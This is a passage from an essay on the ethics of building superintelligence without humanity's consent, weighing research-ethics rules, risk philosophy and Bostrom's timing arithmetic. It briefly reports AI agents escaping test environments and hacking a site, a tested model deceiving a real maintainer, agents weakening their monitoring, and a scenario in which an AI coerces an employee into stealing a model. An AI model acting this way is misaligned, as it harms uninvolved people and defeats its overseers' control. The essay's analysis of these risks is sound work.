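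A review board can waive consent for some studies. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions, all of which a study has to meet. A later revision of the rule added a fifth, on identifiable data. If the Common Rule covered the building of a superintelligence, the four would apply as follows:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk. A chance of human extinction far exceeds that.
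- The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. It would, if the system killed them or took away their say over their future.
- The researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver. This is true, since nobody could collect eight billion signatures.
- The researchers give subjects further information afterwards, where appropriate. They could do so only if the subjects survived.

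The builders could not get a waiver of consent, because being unable to ask everyone meets only one of the conditions. But the rule doesn't apply to most of them, because under the Code of Federal Regulations it covers research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports, and the leading AI companies pay for most of their research themselves.

### Testing the comparison

Some AI research fits the definition exactly. Sen and colleagues describe how University of Zurich researchers used AI bots to try to change people's minds on a Reddit debating forum without the users' consent. The bots posted about 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as rape survivors or therapists, and adapted their arguments to what users had shared online. The researchers had a question, identifiable people to study and a record of how those people reacted.

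A company trying to build a superintelligence also does research, but mostly on its models. It is not building the system to find out whether humanity survives, so describing it as intending to learn about people works only as an analogy. That hardly defends the company, because medical researchers who expose volunteers to danger can at least say that others will benefit from the knowledge. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

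Most people would not be identifiable subjects either. A chatbot user whose conversations the company studies might qualify, but a farmer who has never touched a computer does not, even though a superintelligence could kill her too. She is closer to what researchers call a third party. In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Sen and colleagues list standards for such studies, including a duty to keep the infection from spreading to anyone else. The volunteers' consent does not cover their neighbours, who are protected instead by containing the infection.

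Containment also gives scientists their unusual freedom to make mistakes. Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, explain that society excuses failed experiments only if they have practically no effect outside the laboratory. Scientists must be able to reverse or interrupt them, or the effects must be negligible. OpenAI did not meet that condition in 2026, when its agents escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Neither did the UK AI Security Institute in July, when a model it was testing tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project, who had not volunteered to take part.

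Yampolskiy's comparison is stronger on safeguards. Nobody has asked the world's population for consent, although whether people could give it is a separate question. Independent review is also largely missing. A university's review board has to approve a federally funded study before volunteers join, but no equivalent board has to approve a company's plan to train a more capable AI. Outside testers do, however, examine some finished models.

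Human subjects have the right to withdraw from an experiment, but nobody could exercise that right with a superintelligence. A volunteer can leave a drug trial, and anyone can stop using a chatbot, but nobody could move beyond a superintelligence's reach.

A rule for stopping an experiment applies only partly to building superintelligence. Companies can set limits at which they will pause, and they can shut down today's models. But the philosopher of technology Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, warns that unexpected behaviour can disable the controls an experimenter relies on to stop, citing the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster. Stopping also may not undo the damage, just as a beam loaded until it buckles stays bent after engineers remove the load.

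Building superintelligence comes closer to meeting the standard for expected benefit in human research than critics of the industry might like. Research ethics does not require every subject to gain from a study, and healthy volunteers in early drug trials often gain only payment. The builders of superintelligence promise cures and wealth for everybody, but they lack an independent judgment that those benefits are large and likely enough to justify the risk.

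Kroes has a more basic objection to the comparison. In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system and controls the conditions. A new technology that depends on laws, companies and users has no such outsider, because everyone who might intervene is part of the system. He therefore urges caution about applying laboratory principles such as informed consent to technology. This is a good reason not to apply the Common Rule word for word, but it is little comfort to the people exposed, since an experiment is usually more dangerous when nobody controls it.

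### Review boards for AI research

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Yampolskiy and Fox, argued that research on general AI is unethical "without careful safety design in advance", a narrower claim than Yampolskiy makes now. It proposed a remedy modelled on medicine, in which boards of AI experts with training in ethics would examine each research proposal. Narrow projects, such as sorting mail or checking spelling, could go ahead. Projects that might lead to general AI would face restrictions ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Safety research would be encouraged as long as its risks were not out of proportion to its benefits.

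Yampolskiy and Fox cited two precedents. University review boards have regulated experiments on people since the 1970s despite limited powers of enforcement. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. The rules set containment standards and prohibited some experiments, including cloning dangerous pathogens. Yampolskiy and Fox say scientists have largely followed them, even though breaking them could have given someone a competitive edge.

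The proposal would be harder to carry out today. A review board might once have cleared most AI research by separating narrow projects from general ones, but the leading companies now build general systems as their main business. The board would have to decide how much danger to accept from nearly all of their work, and those companies employ most of the experts who understand it best. It would also need legal power over privately funded research, whereas the Asilomar rules gained force partly because the US government soon made similar guidelines a condition of its research grants.

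Existing review boards could not simply take on the job, because the Common Rule tells them not to count the long-range effects of applying a study's results among its risks. A board can consider whether a chatbot's answers might distress volunteers, but not whether the study brings an uncontrollable system closer. An AI review board would have to treat those long-range effects as its main concern.

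### Technology as a social experiment

In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger used a broader idea of experimentation. They described engineering as a social experiment, because nobody knows all the effects of a new technology until people use it. They thought the people affected should give informed consent. Where engineers could not identify those people individually, they said, a group with similar interests and exposure could consent on their behalf, once the information a rational person would need had been widely published.

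Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, finds it unworkable to require informed consent from a group. Requiring unanimity would let a single member block a technology however much good it would do, and he doubts that majority approval still counts as informed consent. For a truly new technology, the information a rational person would need in order to consent may not exist yet.

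Krohn and Weyer show how much society learns through accidents. In 1975 someone using a candle to look for leaks started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A large government study of reactor safety, published the year before, did not include fires in cable insulation among the events that could start a major accident. Tests after the fire revealed unexpected weaknesses in almost all American reactors. The only complete test of a safety theory is the accident it is supposed to prevent, and nobody can learn from that test if nobody survives it.

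Van de Poel replaces individual consent with sixteen conditions, which he derives from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and acting justly. The table applies them to the companies' attempts to build superintelligence as of December 2026.

| Van de Poel's condition | Do the attempts meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits | Partly. Developers test models before release, but they could learn much more from weaker systems first. |
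| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly. Companies monitor their agents, and some agents have weakened the monitoring. |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Partly. Companies can withdraw today's models but might be unable to stop a superintelligence. |
| 4. Reasonable containment of risks | Partly. Test environments exist, and agents have escaped from them. |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up, to limit harm and learn more | Partly. Each model follows a weaker one, but competition sets the pace. |
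| 6. Flexibility, with no lock-in | No. People could not go back if the system resisted. |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | No. Losing control could end people's ability to recover from mistakes. |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefits | Yes, provided that the system is safe. |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Partly. Each company answers for its own models, but nobody answers for the race. |
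| 10. Informed subjects | Partly. Companies publish warnings and incident reports, often after the event. |
| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | No. Some governments encourage faster AI development, but no legislature has approved building a superintelligence. |
| 12. Subjects' influence over the experiment | Partly. Voters and customers have some indirect influence. |
| 13. Subjects' right to withdraw | No. |
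| 14. Protection or extra benefit for vulnerable people | No. Children and the sick would face the same danger as everyone else. |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | No. Everyone would share the danger, while the owners would decide who benefits. |
| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | No. Extinction is irreversible and leaves nobody to compensate. |

On this reading, the attempts meet one condition, partly meet eight and fail seven. The verdicts are debatable, and van de Poel says each condition is an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not an item on a checklist. Some failures are also easier to repair than others. A parliament could vote on superintelligence next year, but it could not make extinction reversible or give people a way to withdraw from a superintelligence that somebody had already built and lost control of.

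Van de Poel might object to the use of his framework here. He argues that experts who try to foresee a technology's effects are drawn to thrilling but very unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet, and that these distract from more likely harms. He prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it. That approach suits chatbots in schools or AI in hiring, where a mistake hurts some people and the rest can learn from it. For superintelligence, it is suitable only if losing control is as improbable as grey goo or would happen slowly enough for people to respond.

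### Would every new technology be an experiment?

Krohn and Weyer reserve the word "experiment" for cases with a theoretical design and hypotheses, a situation in which somebody can test them, and an organised research process. They say it would be "too extensive" to apply the word to every social change. If it covered anything with uncertain effects on people who did not agree to it, the printing press, the contraceptive pill and the smartphone would all have been experiments on humanity. Where there is no organised research process, Krohn and Weyer prefer the phrase "hazardous evolutionary changes", which some critics of the AI companies might find more accurate.

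Van de Poel counts a technology as experimental if people have little experience of using it. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because engineers have run reactors for decades but have hardly any experience of storing waste for the 10,000 years it may need. By this test, superintelligence is as experimental as a technology can be, because nobody has any experience of it.

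The test still puts superintelligence in the same class as Google Glass, so it cannot explain why only superintelligence might deserve a ban. The explanation has to come from the size of the harm and whether people could reverse it. People who disliked Google Glass could avoid it, and Google could take it off the market. An uncontrolled superintelligence could irreversibly affect everyone at once.

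The builders' own warnings are another difference. Smartphone companies did not warn that their products might kill everyone, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". A signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence writes in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, that the heads of the leading companies have acknowledged the risk of extinction many times, though they now prefer to be vague about it. Critics who regard such warnings as marketing may be right about some of them, in which case the companies that issued them are misleading the public about their products. Any company that believes its own warning is knowingly exposing others to the danger.

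The philosopher Martin Peterson has questioned whether it helps to think of technologies as experiments. In *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), van de Poel discusses Peterson's objection that doing so replaces the traditional question of whether a technology is acceptable. For superintelligence, replacing that question has some value. Nobody can yet say whether every possible superintelligence would be acceptable, but people can judge whether a particular company should be allowed to try to build one with its present methods and safeguards.

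However, the word "experiment" may not matter much to the moral argument. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* imagines a neighbour who does chemistry in his apartment. His latest experiment may help to cure cancer if it works, but has a reasonable chance of levelling the building if it fails. The narrator calls the police, who would have just as much reason to come if the man were making fireworks to sell and had no interest in learning anything. He wrongs his neighbours by exposing them to a grave danger without asking them, and Yampolskiy could make the same point about superintelligence in premise 4 of his argument without mentioning research.

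### When physicists judged a risk to everyone

Scientists have twice had to decide whether their own work might destroy the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and this might release enough energy to fuse the nitrogen in the surrounding air as well.

A nuclear fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it. As the gas gets hotter, its electrons radiate more energy when they pass close to nuclei. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, concluded that ignition was practically impossible. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the calculation in detail. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts very readily and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

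The physicists exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945, and nobody had asked the public. The detailed report, dated August 1946, recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her the project would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any such probability. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

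The atmosphere did not catch fire, but fallout landed on ranches and villages in New Mexico whose residents had received no warning. Calculations from the same weapons programme were also sometimes wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on a Japanese fishing crew. American doctors then enrolled the islanders in a medical study, so people harmed by accident became research subjects in the ordinary sense.

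The other case concerns particle colliders. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to smash gold nuclei together at record energies. Some people feared that the collisions could create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review this and other disaster scenarios.

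Much of their case rested on a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. Physicists at CERN, the European particle laboratory, looked for a bound on the risk that did not depend on the Moon. Nuclei also collide in open space, and dangerous strangelets made there would eventually fall into stars and blow them up. The physicists used the rarity of stellar explosions to put the chance of disaster at no more than about one in 50 million over the life of the experiment.

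CERN made similar arguments in 2008, before switching on the Large Hadron Collider. Its review estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 of the collider's research programmes. Critics had pointed out that a tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, whereas one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap even the fast ones, yet have survived.

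These reviews had weaknesses too. Most of the reviewers were physicists with a professional interest in the experiments. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued in 2004 that a risk of one in 50 million was not obviously acceptable, since it amounts to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later pointed out that when a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that it contains a mistake may be far larger. But outsiders could read the arguments, find the gaps and make the physicists fill them.

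AI developers have nothing comparable. The physicists could reduce each danger to a precise physical question, such as whether a gas loses energy faster than it gains it, but no known law connects the size of an AI system to the chance that it will turn against people. There is also no long natural record of harmless trials, as there was for particle collisions on the Moon. Evidence from weaker models helps, but a more capable system may behave differently because it is more capable, and unlike a proton in a collider, it may recognize that it is being tested.

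Hinton's 10 percent estimate of the risk from AI is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, but the figures are hard to compare because Hinton's is a personal judgment and someone else could reasonably give a much lower one. A review like Brookhaven's would have to replace such judgments with an upper limit that hostile experts could check, and nobody yet knows how to calculate one for a superintelligence.

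## Can people consent to a risk that nobody can describe?

People can consent to a risk that nobody can calculate, as long as someone tells them honestly how little anyone knows. Volunteers in trials of new drugs do this regularly. So Yampolskiy is probably wrong that ignorance prevents anyone from consenting to superintelligence. But humanity as a whole could not consent, because some people would refuse and billions of others are too young to be asked or have not been born.

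### What makes consent valid

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp set out the usual elements of informed consent in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), a chapter of their history of the subject:

- Competence: the person is capable of making the decision.
- Disclosure: someone gives the person the relevant information.
- Comprehension: the person understands it.
- Voluntariness: nobody forces or manipulates the person.
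- Consent: the person agrees.

Faden and Beauchamp think this list owes too much to medical law, with its focus on what doctors have to tell patients. A doctor who needs an operation may already know the risks, so she can give informed consent even if nobody explains them to her. They see authorisation as the essential element. A person authorises a proposal when she understands it well enough, is largely free from other people's control, and intentionally gives somebody permission to go ahead. She also accepts some responsibility for what follows. Someone who just goes along with a doctor's orders has not authorised anything, just as a child who submits to a school principal's spanking has not given permission for it.

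Consent can also mean something that satisfies an institution's rules, and a person can consent in one sense without consenting in the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a 19-year-old, Carol, who gives a kidney to her badly injured twin after long discussions with the doctors. She understands what she is doing and authorises the operation, but her consent is not legally valid because her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21. The reverse happens when a patient signs a valid form without understanding it.

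### The argument from ignorance

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot consent to a superintelligence because nobody can explain or predict it, so nobody can disclose or understand what they would be agreeing to. If he is right, no vote, payment or information campaign could produce consent, and even an enthusiast who asked a company to build a superintelligence would not have consented to it.

The weak point is the inference that if nobody can predict what a system will do, nobody can disclose its risks. Unpredictability in Yampolskiy's sense concerns a system's specific actions, and consent rarely depends on those. A patient can consent to an operation without being able to predict each movement of the surgeon's hands, because she knows what the operation is for and what might go wrong.

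The worst outcomes of superintelligence are also easy to describe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people by who intended the killing: a state, an institution, a few individuals, the AI itself or nobody. In the story where nobody intended it, robots gradually take over work and politics, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. Real events would almost certainly be different, but anyone who has read the story knows what is at stake.

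Yampolskiy could reply that no such list is complete because, as Conitzer argues, a superintelligence might have options that can't be described in human concepts. Someone who agreed to superintelligence would be agreeing to almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that bioethicists usually disapprove of such blanket consent and want patients to keep making decisions as treatment goes on.

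Even if it is unwise to consent to a risk that nobody can describe, it may still be possible. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make every decision about her treatment. Similarly, a person who understands that the consequences of superintelligence are open-ended could consent to them.

A stricter standard would also invalidate much of the consent that medicine relies on. People who join trials often misunderstand risk statistics, or think a study is meant to benefit them when its purpose is to gain knowledge. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* argues that people should be able to take part without substantial understanding if that is probably what they would prefer. On this model, consent depends largely on whether the researchers treat people fairly. An AI company could meet part of that fairness requirement by being honest about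 what it does not know.

### What drug volunteers agree to

The first people to take a new drug also face unknown dangers. *Informed Consent for Phase I Oncology Trials* (Malik and Mejia, 2014) reviewed 54 consent forms for early cancer trials, more than half of them for drugs that no human had taken before. Every form warned of serious risks, unexpected risks and possible death. In other trials, healthy volunteers accept such risks even though, as *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials* points out, they cannot benefit medically. Bioethicists generally consider this consent valid if side effects are unknown only because the research is at an early stage, and not because researchers hid a danger they knew about.

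*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes two trials that went badly wrong. In London in 2006, researchers gave six volunteers TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, at a dose level that had caused no harm in earlier safety studies. All six quickly developed a severe immune reaction and needed intensive care. Ten years later, a volunteer in Rennes died after taking a different drug.

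European regulators issued new guidance after the first trial and revised it after the second. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, the first dose for healthy volunteers should normally be too low to have the drug's intended effect. The researchers set a maximum exposure beforehand and need formal approval to exceed it. They also plan how to increase the dose, when to stop, and how long to wait between volunteers. The London researchers had dosed all six volunteers at the same time, so they could not learn from the first reaction.

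The volunteers therefore accept unknown harm within known limits. AI companies do something similar when they make each model slightly more capable than the last, but they have not set a maximum capability that only an outside body can raise. They also do not know how capable a system can become before a single mistake would kill everyone.

Unlike people living under a superintelligence, volunteers in a trial can also withdraw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to validly consent to a trial they cannot leave, much as they cannot validly consent to slavery. If so, nobody could validly consent to live under a superintelligence that people could never switch off. This supports Yampolskiy's conclusion better than the argument that people don't understand the risk, because it would apply even to someone who understood the system perfectly. It is not decisive,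 since people can validly consent to some irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney.

The most important difference between a drug trial and building superintelligence is that a drug volunteer mainly risks her own life. Someone who understands the dangers of superintelligence and wants it anyway can accept them for herself, but she has no authority to accept them for anyone else.

### When everyone has a veto

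If 99.9 percent of the world's eight billion people agreed to superintelligence, eight million would still have refused. If consent had to be unanimous, any one of them could stop the project, as van de Poel objected.

This rule would stop almost everything if it were applied to other risks. Sven Ove Hansson (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, points out that any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, since each car slightly raises her chance of being killed. Someone living downwind of a power station could shut it down. People would block one another's plans, creating what he calls "a society of stalemates".

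Hansson has other objections to using informed consent outside medicine. A doctor knows who her patient is, but an engineer often cannot say exactly who a project will affect. Hansson also thinks people should help work out the alternatives, whereas informed consent only lets them accept or reject a finished proposal. Identifying the people affected is not a problem with superintelligence, because it could affect everyone. But a yes-or-no question about superintelligence would leave out alternatives such as developing it more slowly, or building only narrow AI systems for medicine.

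Governments make many decisions that affect how many people die, such as changing traffic rules, without getting each person's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the need for demanding forms of consent grows when, among other things, an intervention is riskier or more controversial, or the person carrying it out has more conflicts of interest or less supervision. By those standards, building superintelligence requires far more demanding consent than changing a speed limit. Philosophers have looked for principles that would protect people from such risks without giving everyone a veto.

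### Rights and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether exposing someone to a slight chance of a rights violation already violates that person's rights. If so, nobody would be allowed to drive. Otherwise, there must be a probability above which the risk becomes a violation, and Nozick could not find a principled way to set that threshold. People who believe in strong rights think it is wrong to steal even a pin, so they do not usually ignore a violation because it is small.

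Nozick thought that people may sometimes cross one another's boundaries if they pay compensation. But he thought some acts should be prohibited altogether, partly because people would dread being assaulted even if they knew they would be compensated for their broken arms.

Forbidding a risky activity can also create a duty to compensate. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, Nozick allowed a dominant protection agency to stop people from enforcing their own rights, because of the danger to others, but only if it compensated them. He applied a similar principle to epileptics whom the state forbids to drive, since driving is an ordinary part of other people's lives. He did not think anyone owed compensation to a person forbidden to play Russian roulette on others.

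Since extinction would leave nobody to compensate, a company could only pay people for the risk beforehand, and some would not accept any sum. Nozick's principles therefore strongly support a ban on superintelligence. They would probably not require anyone to compensate the companies, because this ban, like one on Russian roulette, would not deny them an ordinary activity that everyone else could still enjoy, such as driving.

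### What people would agree to

Another approach is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, instead of asking all eight billion of them. In John Rawls's version, people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Hansson thinks this does little to settle questions about real risks, because Rawls's imaginary choosers know nothing about the probabilities, whereas people judging a real danger often know something about them.

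That objection is less serious for superintelligence, since the available probabilities are mostly personal judgments. But not knowing who one will be makes little difference here, because extinction would kill rich and poor alike. The answer depends on what sort of chooser a philosopher imagines. A chooser who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome would refuse to risk extinction, while one who wants the best average prospects might accept a small risk for a large enough benefit.

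Hypothetical consent is also not consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. A woman who would have agreed to an operation has not authorised it if the surgeon never asked her. If reasonable people would agree to a policy, that may help to show that the policy is fair, but it does not mean that anyone has given permission for it.

### Judging before or after the outcome

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, whether an act is permissible depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one, so small benefits to many people cannot simply add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. They disagree about risk because a person's complaint before an event may be very different from their complaint afterwards.

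Suppose a vaccine given to a million children spares them a week of painful illness but kills about one of them. Beforehand, every child accepts a one-in-a-million chance of death in return for a nearly certain benefit, so perhaps nobody has a good complaint. Frick (2015) defends this ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. Afterwards, the dead child's complaint is far stronger than the complaint any other child would have had about a week in bed. Scanlon reasoned in this ex post way.

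Both views face objections. Holm, in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, defends the ex post view but acknowledges that it seems to forbid many valuable activities. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, objects that the ex ante view has implications most contractualists could not accept. For instance, it might permit a lottery that selected a few people for fatal medical experiments, because everyone's prospects could be better beforehand if the experiments cured a common disease. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of risky but useful practices should be compensated.

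The vaccine exposes each child to a separate risk, but a superintelligence could expose everyone to the same one. The table compares the two kinds of risk for eight billion people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of dying.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected number of deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that somebody dies | Practically certain | 1 in a million |
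| Chance that everybody dies | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

The two cases are equally acceptable on the ex ante view, because each person's prospects are the same in both. Counting only expected deaths also makes them equal, but Hansson criticises that method for leaving no room for special caution about large disasters.

Ex post contractualists can distinguish the cases. Separate risks will almost certainly leave about 8,000 people with the strongest possible complaint, while the shared risk will very likely leave nobody with one. If contractualists discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will ever have it, the risk of extinction is easier to justify than the separate risks. If they do not discount it, they must forbid superintelligence and nearly everything else that might kill someone.

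Contractualists compare what individuals lose, and no individual can lose more than her own life. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion separate deaths needs a reason beyond those individual losses, such as the value of the generations that would never exist.

The difference between the two views matters less if the risk is large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. At that level, even an ex ante contractualist would have to convince a healthy ten-year-old that her own expected gain justified a one-in-ten chance of death.

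### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be exposed to harm by others. Other considerations can override this right when the exposure is part of an equitable social system that benefits the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each gains the freedom to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so someone who never drives might still gain from the ambulances and deliveries that roads make possible.

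This explains why most people accept traffic but might reject superintelligence. A farmer cannot expose an AI company to a comparable danger in return, and if she could, both would be less safe. The company would have to offer her something else, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits. Such exchanges also work best when they continue. A town that finds its traffic too dangerous can lower the speed limit and support the injured, but nobody could correct an unfair bargain after an extinction.

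### People who cannot be asked

About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Parents can consent to a dangerous treatment for a sick child because the child stands to benefit, but entering a healthy child in a first-in-human drug trial would be very hard to defend. For a child with a currently incurable disease that superintelligence might cure, building it would resemble the treatment. For most other children, it would be closer to the trial, except that refusing on their behalf would not protect them.

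Future people raise a stranger problem. If a superintelligence killed everyone, future people would never be born, so on many views nobody would exist to have a complaint. If it took control and let humanity survive, many generations might live under an arrangement they had not chosen and could not change. A decision as large as building it would also affect who had children together, and therefore who was born. Those people could not easily claim that the decision made them worse off, because they would not have existed without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

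Every generation makes choices for later ones, and few people consider a new constitution illegitimate because the unborn did not vote on it. The people born later can amend it. This gives people alive today a reason to leave major decisions reversible, even if the unborn have no right of consent.

Other people could say whether they accept the risk, but they have no way to influence the decision. *The Right to AI* (2025) invokes the democratic principle that people affected by a decision should have some input into it. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. A voter in Kenya cannot remove the government of either country, and citizens of a dictatorship cannot be sure that their own government speaks for them in negotiations. A national vote in favour of superintelligence would therefore authorise, at most, the risk to that nation's own people.

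### Does using a chatbot count as agreement?

An AI company might argue that its customers have already agreed by using and paying for its products. People can consent without words. When a nurse shows a patient a needle and the patient silently holds out an arm, many bioethicists treat this as consent to the blood test.

A gesture can show consent when both people know what is about to happen. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a job application is agreeing, at most, to that service and its terms. For Faden and Beauchamp, people consent only if they understand that they are authorising something and intend to do so, and few customers intend to authorise superintelligence when they pay for help with writing. Some have little choice, because their employers require them to use AI. Their payments may help to fund the research, which might give them some moral responsibility for it, but that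 doesn't mean they have given the company permission to do it.

A better-informed customer might subscribe because she wants the company to build a superintelligence, but her consent would not cover anyone else. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which artificial general intelligence may operate freely only inside special facilities, among people who have agreed to deal with it. Eventually a less capable AI outside bribes and frightens an employee into stealing a copy of the general intelligence, which leads to a global war that also affects people outside the facilities, who had not consented.

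### Authorisation by a fair procedure

Since people cannot all consent, the alternative is to use a procedure fair enough that its decision binds even those who disagree. A voter whose candidate loses an election has not consented to the winner's policies, but the winner may still carry them out.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises several ways political philosophers explain this authority. Rawls holds that governments must use power under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. Hélène Landemore defends democracy by arguing that people who think differently make better decisions together than individual experts do. None of the three requires unanimous agreement on each risky project.

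Ignorance is a problem for voters as well as for individuals. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that people can deliberate about trade-offs only if they can know them in advance, and that this is not possible at the frontier of general AI. The objection is strong if voters have to approve a final outcome, but they could instead decide about the next step. A parliament can decide, without knowing what a superintelligence would do, whether a company may train a more capable model, under what conditions, and who can make it stop.

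The procedure would have to give people real authority. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that methods for gathering public input on AI may be democratic in name only. If a company invites comments from thousands of people but decides for itself what they mean, the company still makes the decision.

Democratic authority is also conditional, because voters can withdraw it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that this authority would become unconditional if a superintelligent system influenced political decisions, since nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment. People who lose an ordinary vote have a reason to accept the result, because they can campaign to reverse it. A fair vote could therefore much more easily authorise research that later votes can stop than it could authorise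 a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

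## Could the benefits justify the risk without everyone's agreement?

If superintelligence made lives much longer, the average person alive today might gain from it even if the risk of disaster were high. That doesn't give a company the right to take the risk on everyone's behalf. By the same calculation, waiting is often better, because even a small improvement in safety can be worth a year's delay.

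### Refusing also has victims

About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, some of these people would die because of a ban they were never consulted on. This is the best reply to the argument from consent, which can make refusing to build one look like a safe default.

Bostrom (2026) develops the reply in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will die within a few decades.

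Yampolskiy and Tamlyn Hunt compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she might live for several months, with a small but growing chance of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation could kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. Whether and when she should have it depends partly on whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

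Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### How much risk is worth taking?

Suppose a person has 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would give her *L* years instead, and a failed one would kill her immediately. If the chance of disaster is *p*, building it gives her (1 − *p*) × *L* years on average. This is more than 40 if

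*p* < 1 − 40/*L*

- If success brings 45 years, she gains on average when the risk is below 11 percent.
- If it brings 80 years, the limit is 50 percent.
- If it brings 1,000 years, the limit is 96 percent.

Bostrom's figure for *L* is 1,400 years, how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The limit is then 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. The answer therefore depends mostly on how much longer people would live, which nobody knows.

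The limit also differs greatly between people. If success left everyone with 80 years to live, a patient with five years left would gain time on average at any risk below 94 percent, while a child with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 12.5 percent.

Bostrom then considers more realistic models. In one, people care less about the distant future, so each year counts 3 percent less than the one before. With his figures, this change alone lowers the limit from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

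### When waiting is better

Developers can also build superintelligence later, when they know more about making it safe. Suppose that the risk today is 10 percent and that success would prevent all deaths from then on. A one-year delay would then mean 62 million deaths that success today would have prevented, or about 0.76 percent of the world's population.

If developers launch the system now, 90 percent of people survive on average. If they wait a year, 99.24 percent of people live to see the launch, and the average share who also survive it is 0.9924 × (1 − the new risk). This is more than 90 percent if the new risk is below about 9.3 percent, so a year's delay saves lives on average if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent only half of that year's deaths, a cut about half as large would be enough.

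Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of risk and safety progress. The table gives some of his results from a model without discounting.

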